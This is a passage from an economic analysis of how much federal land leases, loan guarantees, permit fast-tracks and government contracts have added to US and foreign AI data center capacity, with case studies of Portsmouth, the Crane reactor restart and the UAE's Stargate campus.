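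At Oak Ridge, the department held an event for interested companies in October 2025, asked for proposals and received some by the December deadline. Pounds reports in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* that the department is now turning them down. A spokesman said it would concentrate on leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, gave no other reason, and did not rule out data centers at Oak Ridge later. The two parcels on offer totaled only 245 acres, which would hold less than 0.4 gigawatts at the density of the Abilene campus.

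The three active projects have a combined planned capacity of 12.8 gigawatts. None of that can be running yet, since the earliest opening date any developer has given is 2028. Portsmouth accounts for more than three quarters of the total, so the program's effect on compute depends mostly on what federal help contributed there.

### A federal project that starts on private land

On March 20, 2026, two cabinet secretaries and executives from SB Energy broke ground at the Portsmouth site, a former uranium enrichment plant, according to the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026). About two months later, the company asked Ohio for permission to build a data center complex as large as the one planned there on private land nearby (WOUB, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*). The company's application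 describes 10 gigawatts of data centers, with gas plants, on about 1,016 acres (SB Energy, 2026).

The company is planning one campus across both properties. OpenAI agreed in August to lease about 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there for 20 years. OpenAI (2026) describes the project as covering private land and cleaned-up federal land. But Forster (2026) reports in *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* that permit filings suggest construction will start on the private parcels. SB Energy already holds options to buy them.

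Federal land therefore seems to have played little part in the first phase. The government is also helping with permits, although building on private land does not require a lease or an environmental review from the Energy Department. In its notice to the Permitting Council, a federal body that coordinates reviews of large projects, SB Energy asked for help with an Army Corps of Engineers permit to fill streams and wetlands, but said it was not requesting permitting support from the Energy Department.

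In June the Permitting Council (2026) accepted the campus into FAST-41, a program that gives each project a public timetable for its federal permits. The Corps then asked to extend its first deadline for finishing its environmental assessment and deciding on the permit, and the Permitting Council agreed. FAST-41 may still save time compared with an ordinary review.

Power matters more than either. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028, largely from equipment that AEP already has in the area. Enriching uranium took enormous amounts of electricity, so some of that equipment probably exists because of the old plant. If so, the government helped attract the project, but mainly through power lines built decades ago for another purpose. SB Energy could have bought the same private land and asked AEP for the same connection without the 2025 program.

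Another company may have been interested in the old enrichment site before the federal announcement. WOUB reported that New Day Data Centers had proposed a data center there, and Oladimeji (2026) dates reports of that plan to January. This is weak evidence of independent demand, because New Day has no public presence and could be a front for SB Energy.

Federal help probably matters more to the remaining 9.2 gigawatts, which need new gas plants and transmission lines. Japan is to pay for the gas plants under its 2025 trade deal with the United States, according to US officials cited in Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026). A private developer would struggle to arrange that funding alone. OpenAI has committed to pay only when finished capacity becomes available, and it notes that development depends on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

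If federal involvement brought the first 800 megawatts forward by six months, it would add 0.4 gigawatt-years at the site. The national gain could be smaller, because SB Energy and OpenAI have other places to build. TechDefused's *OpenAI and SoftBank commit $1bn to SB Energy* describes a 1.2-gigawatt campus that SB Energy is building for OpenAI in Milam County, Texas. If SB Energy would otherwise have sent its crews and chips there, the help at Portsmouth would have moved compute to Ohio without adding any to the country.

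### Months to first power

The table counts months from the earliest public date for each site. The ideal starting point would be the day the builder gained control of the site, but companies rarely disclose it.

| Site | Land | Starting point | First power | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Private, then federal | Announcement, March 2026 | 0.8 GW planned for 2028 | 22–33 |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Federal | Developer chosen, July 2026 | No date given | 54–77 to completion |
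| Savannah River, South Carolina | Federal | No lease yet | No date given | Unknown |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | State | Announcement, December 2024 | None by September 2026 | More than 21 |
| Adams County, Ohio | Private | Utility filing, by March 2026 | 0.1 GW planned for 2028 | At least 22–33 |
| Average US project powered on site | Varies | Announcement or start of work | First phase | 13 |
| Average US project powered by the grid | Varies | Announcement or start of work | First phase | 25 |

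The averages come from Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who used Epoch AI's dates for 20 large US projects. Some of those dates are forecasts.

Adams County is the closest match for Portsmouth. It is also in southern Ohio, on a former landfill owned by a power company, and its developer has asked the utility AES Ohio for 100 megawatts in 2028 and 1.3 gigawatts by 2032 (Oladimeji, 2026, *New Data Center Build Confirmed in Adams County, Ohio*). The two sites are planned to open in the same year and reach full power in the same year, so federal backing has not given Portsmouth a visible lead. However, Portsmouth is due to open with eight times as much capacity, which may be harder to do in the same time.

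The private site was ahead on permits. By March 2026 the Army Corps had approved construction there, while Portsmouth's developer, SB Energy, had yet to apply to the state. But the two sites may have needed different kinds of permit. WCPO's *Adams County data center could be one of Ohio's biggest power guzzlers*, which appears to describe the private project, says the developers applied for a nationwide permit, a standing approval for work that does little damage to wetlands. SB Energy needs an individual permit, which takes longer whether the land is government or private.

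Companies are building two other private campuses without federal land. Meta expected to finish its Prometheus campus in New Albany, Ohio, in 2026, according to WYSU's *Data center giants Meta and Microsoft try to offset rising utility rates* (2026). That is about two years before Portsmouth is due to open, and Prometheus will draw more than a gigawatt. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, construction of a 1.3-gigawatt site for OpenAI started in the same quarter as the Portsmouth ceremony, but SB Energy did not plan to start work at Portsmouth until October.

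These comparisons are mostly between planned schedules, which tend to slip. If SB Energy starts construction at Portsmouth in October 2026 and opens the site in 2028, the build will take 15 to 26 months, which would be about average or better for a site on the grid. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect future grid projects to take longer, around 30 months, because so many builders are now waiting for connections. At that pace, Portsmouth would get its first power in April 2029.

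### Why federal sites could look slow

Companies had been searching the country for powered land for years before the department offered any, and they took the best sites first. Governments often have land that nobody else wanted. Louisiana's site in Richland Parish stood empty for nearly two decades before Meta came. At Paducah, where enrichment ended in 2013, the department expects cleanup to continue until 2065 and cost about $17 billion, according to ABC News. A data center at such a site could open late even if federal help saved a lot of time.

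A comparison of average build times therefore measures two things at once:

observed gap = effect of the help + gap that would have existed without it

Suppose ten sites would take 18, 20, 22 and so on up to 36 months to build without help. Companies take the five fastest, which average 22 months. The government offers the other five, which average 32, and its help cuts four months from each. Federal sites then average 28 months, six more than private ones. A researcher who compared the averages would wrongly conclude that federal help slowed construction.

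Selection can also make the federal program look better than it is. The department chose four of its 16 sites and has since set one of those aside, so any that open will be the best of the group. Companies drop weak sites too, but usually before the public hears of them. A tracker of large data centers may overrepresent unusually fast projects, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn about their own sample. It includes xAI's first Memphis site, which ran turbines before it had permits.

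The starting date can change the result more than any of this. Abilene took 16 months from land clearing to its first running building, but 45 months from the local approval of Lancium's campus in 2021. Developers that specialize in preparing land often do the early work before an AI company arrives, so private sites look faster when the count starts at the company's arrival. At a federal site the early work is public, so critics can include it in the count.

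A fair comparison would pair government and private sites that started in the same quarter, with first phases of similar size, the same source of power and the same class of wetland and air permits. The paired sites should be on the same utility's grid, or on grids with similar waits for a connection. Their tenants should have equally good access to chips and money, since a half-finished site with no tenant may be delayed for reasons unrelated to its land. The comparison would also need to count sites of both kinds that never opened.

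Even perfect matching wouldn't soon show whether government sites are built faster. If build times at otherwise similar sites vary with a standard deviation of eight months, a researcher would need about 57 pairs to distinguish a three-month saving from chance. The department has three live projects, and even with four pairs, only a difference of about a year would stand out.

Portsmouth may offer a better test. SB Energy plans to build on both private and federal parcels of the same campus, with the same tenant and utility, so researchers could compare how long each parcel takes to get from application to first power. The company will presumably build on the easiest land first, which would still favor the private parcels, but most other differences would disappear.

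The rejected Oak Ridge bidders offer a test of whether leasing federal land adds capacity or only moves it from private land. If they build the same capacity on private land about as soon, a lease at Oak Ridge would have added little to the national total. If they build nothing, federal land was worth more to them. The department has not named the bidders, but it could ask them whether they built elsewhere.

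### The case for compute zones

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, made the fullest argument for federal sites in its early 2025 series *Compute in America*. It proposed "Special Compute Zones", areas where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts each, eventually reaching tens or hundreds of gigawatts in total. Clusters that train AI models don't need to be near their users, so the government could choose sites based on power supply. IFP suggested federal land, existing nuclear sites, coal plants close to retirement and areas with good geothermal resources.

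Under the proposal, the government would help finance new kinds of power plants, speed up permits and use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to prioritize orders for turbines and transformers. In return, AI companies would protect their models well enough to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing them. IFP argues that no company will pay for such protection on its own while its rivals spend their money on more compute.

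Local governments have less control over federal land, and this advantage has become more valuable since then. Residents have opposed the Adams County project, and the two counties around Oak Ridge have adopted two-year moratoriums on data centers, though Pounds notes that these do not apply within the city. A developer who fears a local ban may accept a site that takes longer to develop if nobody can stop the project halfway.

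But IFP acknowledges that leasing federal land can trigger the full federal environmental review that private sites often avoid. It criticized a January 2025 order by President Biden for opening federal land without solving this permitting problem, and wanted exemptions and emergency procedures to shorten the reviews. Without those, offering federal land could slow a project down.

The Energy Department's program has not matched the speed of the two projects IFP cites as evidence that the government can move quickly. Those are the first COVID-19 vaccine, developed in nine months when new drugs usually took ten years, and the first American commercial nuclear plant, finished about three years after groundbreaking. After asking for offers, the department took about eight months to choose developers for Paducah and about ten for Savannah River. A private developer can skip that step. Builders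 at Abilene started six buildings a month before the department published its list and had opened them by November 2026, 19 months after the list came out.

The department's program is only a partial trial of IFP's idea. Most of the 16 sites offered land and old infrastructure. Portsmouth is the only one with a project above the 5-gigawatt threshold, and it comes closest to the full package, with a permit fast track and government-arranged money for power plants. The results so far are evidence against the narrower claim that federal land alone saves time, but there is little evidence on whether priority for turbines or shorter reviews would.

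Priority for turbines would also make federal sites look better than they should in a comparison, because a turbine that goes to a zone may be one that another site doesn't get. Phillips-Robins and colleagues prefer measures that increase the supply of such equipment, and warn that directing it from Washington could go wrong.

### Britain, the Emirates and the cost of waiting

Differences between countries are larger than those between American sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ran their cost model of a 100-megawatt data center for ten countries. To estimate revenue, they assumed that customers pay $10 an hour for each Nvidia GB200 chip and that the chips are busy 70 percent of the time. They subtracted the costs of building, power, staff and taxes over 12 years, added a value for the site at the end, and discounted everything at 6 percent a year, so that money earned later counts for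 less.

The United Arab Emirates ranked first, with a data center there worth 3.5 percent more than the same one in the United States, which ranked second. Germany ranked last. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. Doubling the price of electricity would cost an American site $441 million, less than a year's delay would cost.

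The ranking depends on assumptions that affect a data center's value more than its location does. Five percent more revenue would raise that value by about 8.5 percent, more than twice the Emirates' advantage, but the model assumes equal revenue everywhere. Because the model counts money by the year, the first six months of delay cost $353 million and the next six only $190 million. The model's main conclusion, that speed is worth more than cheap power, seems more reliable than the order of the countries near the top.

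The model's build times are rough averages of two cases, one in which the builder runs gas turbines until the grid connection is ready and one in which it waits for the connection. For the United States, the researchers raised their measured averages of 13 and 25 months to 18 and 30 to allow for longer queues. For other countries, they had data on fewer projects and relied more on guesswork. Their estimate for grid connections in India, for example, is based mainly on two data centers. They describe their confidence in the estimates outside the United States as moderate to low.

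Their estimates also begin only once a project has its major permits and has settled how it will get power. A government that cut early permitting from two years to one would not improve its position in these estimates. The comparison therefore omits much of what federal sites and Britain's zones are supposed to speed up. An industry operator told the researchers that companies usually seek permits for several sites at once, so other steps, such as obtaining power, delay them more.

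The next table uses their build times to show what would happen if a company moved a 1-gigawatt campus out of the United States. It assumes that the chips would sit idle until the new site was ready.

| Country | Months from approval to first operation | Change in world compute, gigawatt-years |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 22 | +0.17 |
| United States | 24 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 34 | −0.83 |
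| South Korea | 40 | −1.33 |
| Germany | 42 | −1.50 |

A successful national program could therefore reduce the world's compute for a while, by attracting a campus to a country where construction takes longer. The loss would be smaller if the company used the chips elsewhere in the meantime.

Britain's AI Growth Zones offer discounted electricity, faster planning decisions and faster grid connections. New data centers there typically wait five to seven years for a connection, and the government hopes to cut that by up to five. A 2010 reform offers some precedent. It let power plants connect before the grid upgrades they needed were complete, and average connection times fell by five years. However, those connections were for generators rather than data centers, and consumers now pay at least £1 billion a year to plants that the grid operator has to switch off.

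Taking five years off the queue would not add five years of extra compute, because a company that faces a six-year wait in England will usually build somewhere else, often in Texas or Norway, where a campus can open in about two years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues mention a 720-megawatt project in Northumberland that is due to open in 2030 and reach full size only in 2036. Its builder may have good reasons to wait, but few AI companies would leave chips in storage until then. For most projects, the zones would increase Britain's compute by attracting data centers that would otherwise be built abroad.

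The electricity discount should add even less to the total. British industrial users pay about three times the American price, so the saving would be real, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues think a data center that can open will earn enough to pay for its power. They rate the zones' faster approvals more highly, along with a French program that lists 12 sites that already have land permits. By contrast, the European Union's plan for large public-private computing centers, called Gigafactories, had produced no construction more than a year after its announcement.

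In the Emirates, officials can order state-owned utilities to serve AI projects first. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi started construction in mid-2025, and Epoch AI expects its first 1.4-gigawatt phase to be complete by January 2028, or a few months earlier if all goes well. About two and a half years is fast for a site of that size, though Hyperion is due to have similar capacity running at about the same time. The national estimate of 22 months relies heavily on this one unfinished campus, so it isn't separate evidence that the Emirates build quickly.

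War has since made the forecast less certain. In March 2026 Iran struck two of Amazon's data centers in the Emirates, and it has threatened the Stargate campus. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a short war, with a six-month delay and higher insurance costs, would make a data center in the Emirates worth 1.7 percent less than an American one. In a long war the gap would be 7.8 percent. A campus that stands idle or burns down would also reduce the world's compute if its chips could have run safely elsewhere.

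How much the Abu Dhabi campus adds to the world total depends on whether chips or electricity is scarcer. If chips are scarcer, the campus uses chips that another site would have run, and it adds close to nothing. If American companies have chips that they can't power, as Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella has said of his own company, a foreign site with electricity can put them to work. Assuming the two cases are equally likely, the expected addition from the first phase is 0.7 of its 1.4 gigawatts, and less once American sites have enough power for their chips.

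Gulf money could add more compute if it paid for chips that nobody else would have ordered. IFP notes that Gulf sovereign wealth funds can cover the upfront cost of a data center. But these funds also invest in American projects. The Abu Dhabi investor MGX is a partner in Stargate's US venture, so its money could have bought chips without a campus in Abu Dhabi.

Some foreign demand is also local, because privacy laws require certain data to stay within a country and uses such as live translation work better with a data center nearby. A data center in Texas could not easily serve those customers, so a campus built for them is more likely to represent extra demand. This argument is stronger for modest data centers in many countries than for a gigawatt campus in the Gulf, because OpenAI could train models or serve distant users from almost anywhere with power.

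## Loans, guarantees and government purchases measured against the buildout

We can set a rough upper limit on the compute that government loans, guarantees and contracts caused by comparing their dollar value with the cost of data centers. That limit is low for most of the help so far, but it rises sharply if a project could not have borrowed at all without the government.

### What a guarantee is worth

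Because a guarantee lowers the borrower's interest rate, the saving in any year is

saving = amount still owed × cut in the interest rate

A government guarantee that lowers the interest rate on a $1 billion loan by two percentage points saves the borrower about $20 million in the first year. The saving shrinks as the borrower pays down the loan. If it repays the principal evenly over 20 years, and we discount the savings at 6 percent a year, the guarantee is worth about $142 million.

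Chips lose their value too quickly for a 20-year loan, so this example uses a five-year one. A 1-gigawatt AI campus costs about $38 billion on Epoch AI's current figures. If a government guaranteed that whole sum and this cut the interest rate by two percentage points, a builder repaying the loan evenly would save $760 million in the first year. The savings over five years would have a present value of about $2 billion, enough to build 5 percent more capacity. Louisiana's sales tax exemption has a slightly larger effect. Both estimates assume that the builder can get the chips and power.

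The US Department of Energy runs the main federal lending program for electricity. According to Latitude Media, in the program's largest deals the Treasury makes the loan and the department guarantees it, so officials use "loan" and "guarantee" for the same arrangement. The Department of Energy's *Energy Dominance Financing Office Celebrates One Year* (2026) puts the office's available lending authority at more than $250 billion. The deals examined here pay for power plants and power lines, so they can add compute only by supplying more electricity or supplying it sooner.

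### The Crane reactor

On November 18, 2025, the department lent Constellation Energy $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, now named the Crane Clean Energy Center. The 835-megawatt unit had shut down in 2019 for economic reasons. Constellation had already agreed in 2024 to sell the unit's power to Microsoft for 20 years, and expected to spend $1.6 billion on the restart. Gardner reported for Reuters that the company had hired hundreds of workers and ordered major equipment by the time the loan closed.

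Greg Beard, the head of the loan office, told reporters that Constellation could have got a bank loan without the government's help. *Constellation Secures $1 Billion Federal Loan For Three Mile Island Restart* (Dalton, 2025) also reports his view that the company could have completed the project without federal money. Officials usually want credit for the projects they finance, so this admission is strong evidence that the project didn't depend on the loan. Constellation didn't need the loan because it was a strong borrower. Its strength as a borrower also let the office approve and close the loan in one step, according to the Department of Energy's *EDF Project* page.

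Constellation may have been counting on cheap federal money when it decided to restart the reactor. ENR reported in 2024 that the company had applied for a $1.6 billion federal guarantee several months before October of that year. But the saving was too small to matter much. According to Utility Dive, Constellation pays 0.375 percentage points more than the Treasury's borrowing rate. If a private lender would have charged one percentage point more than Constellation pays, the loan saves $10 million a year. A reactor of this size running 90 percent of the time would produce 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year, so the saving comes to about $1.50 per megawatt-hour.

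Constellation's shares rose 5.8 percent the morning after the announcement. With roughly 310 million shares outstanding, that added about $6 billion to the company's value, six times the loan. The interest savings are worth less than $150 million today even if they last 30 years, so investors must have been responding to something else, perhaps a sign of wider federal support for nuclear power or unrelated news.

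A faster grid review probably did more for the project. In June 2025 Constellation moved the restart from 2028 to 2027 after PJM, the regional grid operator, sped up its review of the connection. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, had pressed PJM for a faster review, and quotes Constellation's chief executive crediting two federal agencies with helping to "vastly expedite" the work. If the reactor opens a year early, it will produce an extra 0.84 gigawatt-years of electricity. That could run about 0.7 gigawatts of computing equipment for a year, but only if Microsoft had that much equipment waiting for power. The reactor will feed the regional grid to offset Microsoft's consumption, so the gain in compute is likely to be smaller.

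### Power lines and utility loans

American Electric Power (AEP), which owns utilities in 11 states, closed on a $1.6 billion federal guarantee on October 16, 2025, to help rebuild nearly 5,000 miles of transmission lines in Indiana, Michigan, Ohio, Oklahoma and West Virginia. The Department of Energy had conditionally approved the guarantee that January, in the last days of the Biden administration. The department's announcement, *LPO Announces Conditional Commitment to AEP* (2025), estimated that the upgrades would raise transmission capacity by about 70 percent.

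Extra transmission could help data centers. AEP (2025) reported that it had identified the upgrades mainly to support data centers, AI and manufacturing, and that customers had committed to expansions needing 24 gigawatts more power by the end of the decade. But the company was already planning to invest $54 billion between 2025 and 2029. The guaranteed loan equals about 3 percent of that, and the expected interest savings of $275 million about 0.5 percent.

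AEP described the guarantee as a way to save customers money and did not call it a condition for building the lines. Its chief executive, Bill Fehrman, said the savings would allow additional investments, which could mean extra capacity. But the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan Guarantee to Strengthen U.S. Grid Reliability* (2025) sets out a rule that utilities must pass the financial benefits on to their customers, and AEP can't spend the same $275 million on both lower bills and new equipment.

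The table lists the Crane and AEP deals and five later ones. The last column gives what the lender or borrower publicly said the money would change.

| Date | Borrower and purpose | Amount | Commitments before the loan | Stated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | AEP, 5,000 miles of lines | $1.6 billion | Customers committed to 24 GW of new demand | Lower bills, some further investment |
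| November 2025 | Constellation, Crane restart | $1 billion | 20-year sale to Microsoft | Cheaper capital; a bank would have lent |
| February 2026 | Southern Company, 16.7 GW of new and upgraded plants | $26.5 billion | Regulators had approved almost 10 GW in Georgia | Lower bills |
| June 2026 | Westinghouse and partners, parts for 10 reactors | $17.5 billion, conditional | Letters of intent with seven possible partners | Reactors up to three years sooner |
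| July 2026 | AEP Texas, 2,800 miles of lines | Up to $3.26 billion | Letters of agreement for up to 41 GW of new demand | Lower bills, a stronger grid |
| October 2026 | Constellation, 1.1 GW from existing reactors | Up to $5 billion, conditional | Meta had bought the output of one of the plants | More power, lower costs |
| October 2026 | Alliant Energy, 2.6 GW of new and upgraded plants | $5.1 billion | No data center contract named | More power, lower costs |

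The expansion supported by the largest loan may not have needed federal money to start. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power gets largest federal energy loan to aid data center expansion* (2026) reports that Georgia's regulators approved almost 10 gigawatts of new capacity in 2025, nearly all of it for data centers. Southern Company, which owns Georgia Power, raised its five-year spending plan to $81 billion a week before the loan closed. A former loan official told Latitude Media that Southern could have completed a similar deal before January 2025, but asked the loan office to wait because the company did not want to be associated with the Biden administration. Southern didn't respond to questions about this. If the account is accurate, Southern delayed the loan by about a year while its expansion went ahead.

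The same official said of the financing that "it doesn't really matter what it funds", because the cheaper interest lowers costs across the whole utility. The gigawatts in the announcement are therefore a poor measure of what the loan caused. They also overstate new capacity, because the 16.7 gigawatts include 6.3 gigawatts of nuclear power from existing reactors that will get upgrades or longer licenses. The planned upgrade to two of these reactors, at Georgia's Plant Vogtle, adds only 3.4 percent. If all 6.3 gigawatts gained that much, the increase would be about 0.2 gigawatts.

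The two October 2026 deals have the same weakness. *DOE announces $10.1B in loans to Constellation, Alliant, for 3.7 GW* (Walton, 2026) adds the two loans together, although Constellation must still meet several conditions before it gets any money. One of the plants Constellation will upgrade is Clinton in Illinois (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces $5 Billion Loan to Boost Nuclear Power*, 2026). Meta agreed in June 2025 to buy that plant's entire output for 20 years, so a private customer was again in place first. Alliant has received its money, but the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes $5.1 Billion Loan to Lower Electricity Costs* (2026) does not split its 2.6-gigawatt total between new plants and upgrades.

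In Texas, the risk is counting demand that never appears. Tamborrino (2026) reports in *Energy Department closes $3.26B loan to support Texas grid* that the 41 gigawatts AEP Texas cites are "potential" additions through 2030. Data center developers often request power from several utilities for the same project, so much of that demand may never need a power line.

We can turn the five closed loans into a ceiling in two ways. The first uses the interest saved:

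- Southern expects to save a little over $300 million a year, which implies a rate cut of about 1.1 points.
- The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Closes Loan to AEP Texas* (2026) puts savings there at $685 million over 30 years, or $23 million a year.
- If the savings for AEP's other lines and for Alliant also last 30 years, they come to about $9 million and $33 million a year.
- Crane adds perhaps $10 million.

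The total is about $375 million a year. If the utilities gave all of it to AI companies, and money were the only limit on construction, it would pay for about 10 megawatts of new compute each year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend nearly 2,000 times that $375 million in 2026.

The second way is to ask whether the power plants would have been built without the loans. Southern's 5 gigawatts of new gas plants, Alliant's 2.6 gigawatts and the Crane reactor total about 8.4 gigawatts. If each had a 5 percent chance of not being built without federal money, the expected gain is 0.42 gigawatts of electricity, enough for about 0.35 gigawatts of computing equipment. This estimate doesn't subtract any displacement or the power that will go to homes and factories. The 5 percent is an assumption, but it affects the estimate more than anything we know about interest rates.

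A case in California offers some evidence that a loan guarantee is unlikely to determine whether a project gets built. The Biden administration finalized a $15 billion guarantee for the utility PG&E on its last day in office, and the next administration put the deal in doubt. Latitude Media reports that PG&E then warned investors of higher costs for its customers. We would expect this if the guarantee had lowered the cost of projects the utility was going to build anyway.

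### OpenAI and the federal backstop

AI companies have also considered asking for guarantees on the data centers themselves. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a government "backstop" could make it cheaper to finance chips and let companies borrow more against them. Within hours, Friar wrote that OpenAI was not seeking one and that her use of the word had muddied her point. The next day, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout, saying that other companies would replace any that failed. Altman then wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers, though it had discussed guarantees for American chip factories.

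The retraction covered only one kind of help and did not affect OpenAI's request in late October that the White House extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centers.

Friar's point about borrowing more could make a guarantee much more valuable than the interest it saves. Suppose lenders will cover 60 percent of a $38 billion campus without a guarantee and 80 percent with one. The builder's contribution falls from $15.2 billion to $7.6 billion, so the same cash can start two campuses. That could double what a builder builds if it is short of cash but has access to chips and power, while the interest saving in the earlier example would have added only 5 percent.

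OpenAI found other funding and has made very large commitments without a federal guarantee. In February 2026 it announced $110 billion of new investment from Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank. According to Axios, Nvidia also guaranteed OpenAI's August lease of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio, so its chip supplier provided some of the support that Friar had suggested governments might offer. The Ohio project will still have government help, including money from Japan for its gas plants. Nobody can observe how much OpenAI would have built with a federal guarantee.

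A request for help is weak evidence that a company needs it. Any borrower gains from a lower rate, and applying costs little compared with saving $20 million a year. Constellation applied for a guarantee although a bank would have lent to it. Denials are weak evidence too. OpenAI, for example, had good reason to play down any interest in federal support after the public reaction in November.

A borrower's behavior after losing help is better evidence. The department has canceled a guarantee of nearly $5 billion for the Grain Belt Express, a planned power line that would carry 5,000 megawatts from Kansas toward the Midwest. If private investors finish the line on its original schedule, the guarantee was unnecessary. If the line opens late or never opens, the case that federal credit mattered would be much stronger, though researchers would still have to rule out the project's other problems.

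### What governments buy

Government purchases could also help a builder by giving it a customer to show to lenders. Headlines usually give a contract's ceiling, which is the most an agency may spend. The amount the agency has set aside, called the obligation, can be far smaller. In June 2025 the Defense Department signed an agreement with OpenAI with a $200 million ceiling and obligated just under $2 million at signing. The next month it gave Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements with the same ceiling.

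Altman expected OpenAI to end 2025 with revenue running at more than $20 billion a year. Even if the Defense Department had spent the full $200 million within a year, that would have been about 1 percent of that revenue. The amount the department obligated at signing was about 0.01 percent. Civilian agencies paid even less, since OpenAI and Anthropic offered them a year's access for $1 per agency.

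These sums would not rent much compute. In the cost model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt data center earns nearly $200 million a month when full. The ceiling of one agreement would rent such a site for about a month, and the ceilings of all four together would rent it for about four months. At the same prices, a government would pay about $24 billion a year to rent an entire 1-gigawatt campus.

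Older cloud contracts are larger, but they mostly cover ordinary computing. The Pentagon's main cloud contract, signed in December 2022, lets it buy up to $9 billion of services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle until 2028. If the Pentagon spent the full amount evenly, the four companies would together receive about $1.6 billion a year.

The form of a contract matters as well as its size. Microsoft's promise to buy power from Crane for 20 years assured Constellation of a dependable income before it spent most of the money on the plant. A one-year agreement with a high ceiling and a small obligation gives a lender almost nothing to rely on. Government AI contracts may still bring in private customers who trust a product more once the military uses it, but that effect would be hard to separate from the rapid growth in demand already under way.

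Unlike purchases of AI services, agreements to put new machines at national laboratories involve specific chips at specific sites. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced two systems with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Solstice is to have 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell processors, and Equinox 10,000. If each processor does the work of about 2.5 H100s, the two systems equal 275,000 H100s, or 1.8 percent of the world's stock in January 2026. The department also announced two systems with the chipmaker AMD at Oak Ridge, in a partnership worth $1 billion. AMD and its partners were to supply machines and capital, the laboratory was to host the machines, and both sides would share the computing time.

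That is far more compute than the service contracts could buy, but most of it probably doesn't add to the total. When chips are sold out, a laboratory's order leaves fewer for companies such as Microsoft and OpenAI. The partnerships would add compute if a laboratory had spare power that private builders could not have used. They also give scientists more of the existing compute and the leading AI developers slightly less. Any machine that a laboratory owns outright counts as public capacity, not facilitation.

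### When a loan could decide the outcome

Multiplying a loan by the cut in its interest rate gives the wrong measure of the government's help when no private lender would make the loan at any rate. The project itself then depends on the government, and even a modest sum can determine whether it gets built.

New large reactors may be such a case. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) conditionally committed $17.5 billion to buy the parts that take longest to make for ten Westinghouse reactors, each producing 1.1 gigawatts. Private lenders have good reason to be cautious, because the last two reactors of this design, at Plant Vogtle, cost around $35 billion, more than $20 billion over the original estimate. That project relied on about $12 billion of federal loans. Few utilities would order expensive parts years before they were sure of building a reactor, so a bulk order financed by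 the government could let construction start sooner.

The department expects the loans to save up to three years. If all ten reactors opened three years early, they would supply an extra 33 gigawatt-years of electricity, many times what the Crane restart could gain from its faster grid review. But the reactors are only meant to be under construction by 2030, so they can't power any data center this decade. Westinghouse and a partner must put $1 billion into each project before they can use the federal money, and as of June, the potential partners had signed only letters of intent.

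The utility loan program excludes less established technology, which has more trouble finding lenders. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that projects must use technology already in commercial operation and that borrowers must offer reasonable assurance of repayment. These rules protect taxpayers, but they also favor companies that could have borrowed elsewhere. Federal help was more plausibly decisive for the restart of the Palisades reactor in Michigan, which has a federal loan of up to $1.52 billion, than for Crane. Palisades was the first American attempt to restart a reactor that had closed for decommissioning, and Crane was the second. But Palisades has a weaker link to AI, because rural electric cooperatives agreed to buy its power.

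A small data center builder may also be unable to borrow, especially if its tenant is a young company without a credit rating. Suppose a guarantee raises the chance that a 100-megawatt site gets built from 50 to 100 percent. The but-for share is 0.5, far higher than for Crane, and the expected gain at the site is 50 megawatts. But if chips are scarce and 90 percent of that gain comes at the expense of other sites, the guarantee adds only 5 megawatts to the expected total.

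A sudden fall in private lending would change both numbers. More projects would depend on government money, and displacement would fall because chips and turbines would be unsold. The loan office's $250 billion in authority would then look very large. Georgia Power's expansion of almost 10 gigawatts may cost as much as $60 billion, and at that price the office could finance about 40 gigawatts of power supply. The amount of compute this saved would depend on why lenders had left. Federal loans could keep many gigawatts on schedule if a financial panic had cut off builders whose customers still wanted to pay, but if the customers had disappeared, the loans would pay for power plants with no data centers to supply.

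The money would also have to arrive in time. The department approved and closed Constellation's loan on the same day because the company was such a safe borrower, while AEP waited nine months between conditional approval and closing. Few builders would look as safe as Constellation in a panic, so their loans could take longer to close.

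## National totals and the shortages that limit them

Federal loans and contracts look small beside the whole buildout, but the combined effect of all federal actions in 2025 and 2026 might have been large enough to show up in national totals. The totals can't settle whether it was, because demand for compute surged over the same two years and most data centers approved since January 2025 have not had time to open.

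### Growth before and after the federal acts

The best baseline for construction comes from *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026), a paper by economists mostly at the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which the power industry funds. It counts 21.3 gigawatts of IT capacity that companies added in the United States from 2015 to 2024, excluding cryptocurrency mining, with yearly additions of 1.1 to 6.2 gigawatts. Total capacity grew about 3.5-fold between 2019 and 2024, or roughly 28 percent a year. Growth was faster in the territory of MISO, the grid operator for much of the Midwest and Louisiana, at 43 percent a year since 2020, according to the law firm Day Pitney.

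The table shows construction and spending alongside the main federal acts. The last column adds 24 months, which Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated to be the average time from approval to running chips in the United States.

| Period | Construction or spending | Main federal acts | Typical opening of a site approved then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2024 | 1.1–6.2 GW added a year | None of those below | By the end of 2026 |
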